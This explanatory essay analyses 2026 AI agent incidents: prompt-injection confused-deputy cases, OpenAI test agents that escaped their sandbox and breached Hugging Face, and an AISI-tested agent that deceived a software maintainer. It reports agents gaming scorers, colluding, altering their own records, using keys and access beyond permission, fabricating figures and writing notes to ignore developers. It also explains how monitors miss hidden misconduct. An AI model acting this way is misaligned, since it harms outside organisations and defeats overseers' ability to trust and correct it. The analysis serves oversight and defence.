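In June 2026, people got Meta's support assistant to use its authority to reset passwords on accounts they had no right to. Hardy's compiler similarly used its authority to write to the billing file on behalf of a user who had no such authority.

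Quarkslab fixed its medical assistant by taking the patient's identity from the login session. That fix wouldn't work for a password reset, because a customer who has forgotten a password can't log in. Ordinary software would have to verify the customer's identity another way, such as by sending a code to an address already on the account, before the assistant's reset tool would work.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, had a prompt injection flaw, listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520. The listing means that an attack is possible, not that a criminal carried one out. The flaw is an example of the confused deputy problem because the attack works only if an outsider's text redirects the agent.

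In both cases, unlike in those that follow, the agent would have had no reason to act as it did without the outsider's false request or planted text.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

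OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the attack grew out of a test that some agents could not pass.

Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another through software they shared. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them ended up on one message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

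Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the specified flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and some hoped that Hugging Face held information about it. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

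Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to categorize the reasons 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The categories overlap, and the researchers had no time to check them closely.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
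| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or earlier attempts. This difference affects how the breach should be described, because an agent that steals an answer is at least seeking a correct one, while an agent that studies the scorer is trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

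### Whose goal the breach served

No outsider instigated the breach, but the agents influenced each other. While it was active, one long-running agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 533 agents already using the board, more than 90% joined the attack.

Many of the 700 participants ran on the same model, and all of them were reading the same board, so their decisions to attack weren't independent. If the correlation between those decisions was only 0.1 (a figure invented for illustration), the correction that Kaur applies to similar test prompts would reduce the 700 agents to about ten independent ones. The count of 700 shows the scale of the attack well, but it is a poor measure of how readily a lone agent would start one.

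It is harder to say whose goal the attack served. The hurried accounts agent was trying to get a bill paid, which the company also wanted. The agents in OpenAI's test were trying to get a passing score, and many were confident that their task was impossible. A pass on an impossible task has no value to OpenAI and would spoil the measurement the test was meant to make. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents' aim came from the assignment but no longer fully matched it.

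The board needed volunteers for experiments that could wreck the volunteer's own run, and other agents pressured those whose time was nearly up to take part. One agent was reluctant to give up its remaining time, but concluded that fairness and the value of the results to others justified the sacrifice. An agent that gives up its own task to help others isn't exceeding its permission in order to complete that task. Nobody had told the agents to help one another, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

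This willingness to cooperate matters to any company that plans to have one agent check another. A dishonest clerk first has to find a willing accomplice, but the agents joined strangers within minutes of finding them, often without working out whether it would help their own task. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the board, and none that tried.

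### What the agents recognised and what they hid

A July article in Fortune (2026) argued that the agents were not knowingly hacking Hugging Face and may not have considered their work cheating. OpenAI had already denied that they acted with malicious intent. The transcripts support OpenAI's statement better than the article's argument. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

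Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but a few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but accepted a third agent's veto on the grounds that this would amount to manipulating a person. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent his company saw "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. It could still have known that it had no permission to be there.

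At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded at least once. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed better-hidden ones.

Whenever agents wrote down a reason for altering the record, it was to deceive the scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but very rarely about avoiding notice by people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face. For example, one agent gave malicious code a bland description, apparently to make it look harmless.

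The agents made little effort to hide their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned in training that they didn't need to hide it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning. An agent hiding a long-term plan from its developers would have had more reason to conceal its reasoning than its commands.

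OpenAI had already interrupted the behaviour once. In late June, agents were using the same shared software to leave messages. The software failed under the load on 4 July, and OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and moved to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had set up new message boards. These agents couldn't read the erased messages, so the behaviour must have come from the model and its situation rather than from a plan that earlier agents had passed on. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

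The investigation has limits. The researchers had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, to search it. They note that they could hardly have told if it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

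Their agreement with OpenAI also left out some of the most useful questions about motive: whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR had argued that an investigation should answer both, according to The Decoder. The report is strong evidence that the agents knowingly broke the rules to pass a test, but weaker evidence about what else they would do.

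### The UK institute's 122 runs

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar failure in AISI's own testing. AISI was comparing two simulated networks that agents had to break into. It did 122 runs across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

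| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore acted outside the test's limits in 21% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. Counting runs is better than counting actions because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The other five models stayed within the limits in every run, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour. Even if all five had the same failure rate, 44 runs without a failure would rule out only rates above about 7%.

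In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

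AISI attributes the actions to persistence in the assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, a situation similar to the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agent not to contact or deceive people, because AISI had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction.

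AISI's evidence is mixed on when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it believed it was in an exercise. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a test, it was badly mistaken about its situation. It would be much more worrying if the agent believed he was a real person and deceived him anyway, but the maintainer would have seen the same actions in either case.

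The case also reverses the usual roles of the confused deputy. The agent lacked authority to approve code, so it tried to mislead the maintainer, who had that authority, into using it. It also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. An overreaching agent at one organisation can therefore carry out a prompt injection attack on another, which needs a defence against hidden instructions even if no criminal wrote them.

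Other tests have had similar results. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, on the same day as AISI, a second independent tester disclosed attempts to compromise outside systems. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A misconfigured test can leave an agent wrong about which systems it may attack, so whether a breach was overreach depends on whether the agent had noticed that the systems were real.

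### Six reports from OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misbehaviour, along with six reports. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* summarises the reports and mentions no outside attacker.

Two of the reports describe familiar overreach. A model asked to provide a citation uploaded files to the public internet without permission. Another model found someone's access key online, used it without authorisation and then made up earnings figures. The false figures are more serious than the unauthorised upload, because anyone relying on the work would not have known the model had failed to find the real ones.

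The notes models left for themselves are harder to classify. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the model writes a summary and continues from that. In some summaries written during training, GPT-5.6 Sol instructed itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data. OpenAI found such instructions in roughly 2% of the model's summaries. In 27 of its summaries, an unreleased model from the GPT-6 Astra family instructed itself to disregard the developer's messages.

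These notes work much like prompt injections, except that the model itself writes the instruction earlier in the run and reads it later. A defence that separates trusted text from outside text may not help, because the agent's own summary would normally count as trusted. The company could instead have ordinary software repeat the original instructions after every summary, or have a separate system check the summary for new instructions.

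An instruction to hide mistakes could serve the assigned task if the model has learned that complete-looking results score better. An instruction to ignore developers is more like what an insider with its own aim would write, since it weakens the developers' control over everything that follows. But the press account doesn't establish what the model did with that freedom. Without evidence that the model then pursued a goal of its own, the notes can't show that it had one.

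OpenAI cautions that the six cases are examples and don't measure how often misalignment occurs. The same caution applies to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention and scores each for overreach and deception. METR found elements of both in 25 of them (57%). Because the page collects only deliberate acts, it can't be used to estimate what share of all agent failures are deliberate, but it does show that knowing overreach and concealment often occur together.

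### What a million coding tasks leave out

Google DeepMind reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, using an automated monitor that examined what the agents had done and referred suspicious events to people. Most flagged events were not adversarial. Shah and Flynn report that these events often came from agents misinterpreting a request or being too eager to achieve the user's goal.

The review covers coding work inside a company, so it is closer to ordinary use than a hacking test is. It supports treating carelessness and overreach as the common problems. But Shah and Flynn attribute only most of the flagged events to these problems, so a minority may have had other causes, and their post gives neither the number of events nor a breakdown by cause. They don't rule out a hostile agent, and DeepMind still plans for one.

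Flagged events also can't measure harm that an agent successfully hid. Let $C$ be the number of careless errors and $H$ the number of hidden diversions, and suppose the monitor flags a share $r_C$ of the first and $r_H$ of the second. The ratio of hidden diversions to careless errors among the flagged events is

$$\frac{r_H H}{r_C C}.$$

In a hypothetical case, agents make 1,000 careless errors and 200 hidden diversions in a year. A monitor flags 80% of the errors but only 5% of the diversions, or 800 errors and 10 diversions. Diversions are 17% of all harmful events but only 1.2% of the flagged ones. If the monitor caught no diversions, its output would be the same whether there were 200 of them or none.

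DeepMind measures success partly by recall, the fraction of misaligned behaviours that the monitor catches. Nobody can calculate recall from the flagged events alone, because the total includes events that the monitor missed. Staff can estimate it by planting known misconduct. If they add 100 concealed diversions to the agents' work and the monitor flags five, its recall is about 5% for diversions of that kind. The estimate may not hold for a real agent, which might hide its actions in a way that the staff had not thought of.

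AI monitors may also protect the models they oversee. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that oversight fails if a monitoring model does this instead of flagging failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face readily helped their peers and almost never considered reporting them, though these agents were workers, not monitors. A company could test whether a monitor protects its peers by showing it the same misconduct, attributed sometimes to a copy of itself and sometimes to another developer's model.

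Organisations also miss poorly hidden misconduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. At AISI, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged them on 28 July. AISI had no system to monitor that test in real time.

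Some cases become public only because outsiders find them. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki, which had previously received about 20 edits in a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and that OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The wiki was public, and outsiders would have much less to find if misconduct were confined to a company's own network.

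### Where the cases fit

The table gives the best available explanation for each case. "Overreach" here includes acts an agent knew were forbidden, if they served its assigned task.

| Case | Best fit | Main reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Misled deputy | It used its authority for people who had no right to the accounts |
| Copilot Studio flaw | Misled deputy | The attack needs an outsider's text |
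| Hugging Face breach | Mostly overreach | Agents sought a passing score, but some gave up their own tasks for others |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Overreach | The agent deceived outsiders to finish its task, but may have thought they weren't real |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Cannot be placed | Misconfigured tests may have misled the agents about what was in scope |
| Files uploaded for a citation | Overreach | The upload served the user's request |
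| Unauthorised key and false earnings | Overreach, with concealment | The false figures hid a failure to complete the task |
| Notes about hiding mistakes | Cannot be placed | They could serve the task, a score or another aim |
| Notes about ignoring developers | Cannot be placed | They weaken control, but no further goal is established |
| Messages between isolated training environments | Cannot be placed | The purpose of the messages is unclear |
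| Posts on the German wiki | Cannot be placed | The number of posts doesn't establish a purpose |
| Most events flagged at DeepMind | Mistakes and overreach | The monitor may have missed hidden misconduct |

None of these cases clearly involves an agent that pursued a stable aim of its own and hid it from the people in charge. That isn't evidence that such agents don't exist, because a competent one would be the least likely to appear in the table. The best-documented incidents involve overreach, which a company needs to plan for separately because preparing for misled deputies and scheming insiders doesn't cover it.

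This cause of harm also has its own remedies. OpenAI and AISI had both given agents tasks that the agents could not complete within the rules, or believed they could not. Testers can check that every task has a permitted solution, and AISI is adding such checks. A company can also let an agent report that a job is impossible, and give it as much credit for a correct report as for a finished job. Neither measure would stop a fraudster's hidden text from misleading an agent, and an agent that wanted the money for itself would not use the reporting option.

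### Whether concealed overreach is malicious

Some overreaching agents knew they lacked permission, continued anyway and falsified a record to avoid being caught. Most employers would call a person who did that malicious. Calling an agent malicious combines two judgements that a defender needs to make separately: which evidence to trust and what the agent will do next.

When handling evidence, the defender should treat such an agent as hostile. If an agent will alter its transcript to improve its score, an investigator can't rely on any record the agent was able to change. The agents at OpenAI meant to fool an automated scorer, but people read the same transcripts and could be misled too. Hugging Face also had to shut the agents out and revoke credentials without waiting for an analysis of their motives, as it would have done with criminals.

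Predicting what an agent will do next depends on why it caused harm. An agent that cheats because it can't otherwise pass should become less dangerous when it has a task it can complete, but a thief would not. If the company treats the cheating agent as a thief, it may replace it with a copy of the same model, leave the impossible task in place and get the same result. After OpenAI's July restart, a new set of agents quickly returned to the behaviour of the old one.

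One objection is that the distinction between an untrusted insider and a confused deputy is too generous to the deputy. An agent that will deceive people to finish a task may deceive them about anything that gets in the way of a task, including an attempt to shut it down. Its aim comes from the user, but it uses the methods of a hostile insider, and agents usually have a task. This is a good reason to apply the same hard limits to both, but a weaker reason to expect both to be equally persistent. The deputy's aim ends with the task unless it has passed that aim to others, as some agents did through the message board.

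The defender also needs a way to tell the two apart. Investigators at OpenAI could do so mainly because the agents wrote down their reasons and made little effort to disguise them. That evidence may become scarcer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's own evaluations of GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. If such a model broke into another company's systems, investigators might have a full list of its actions and still be unable to tell whether it was trying to pass a test.
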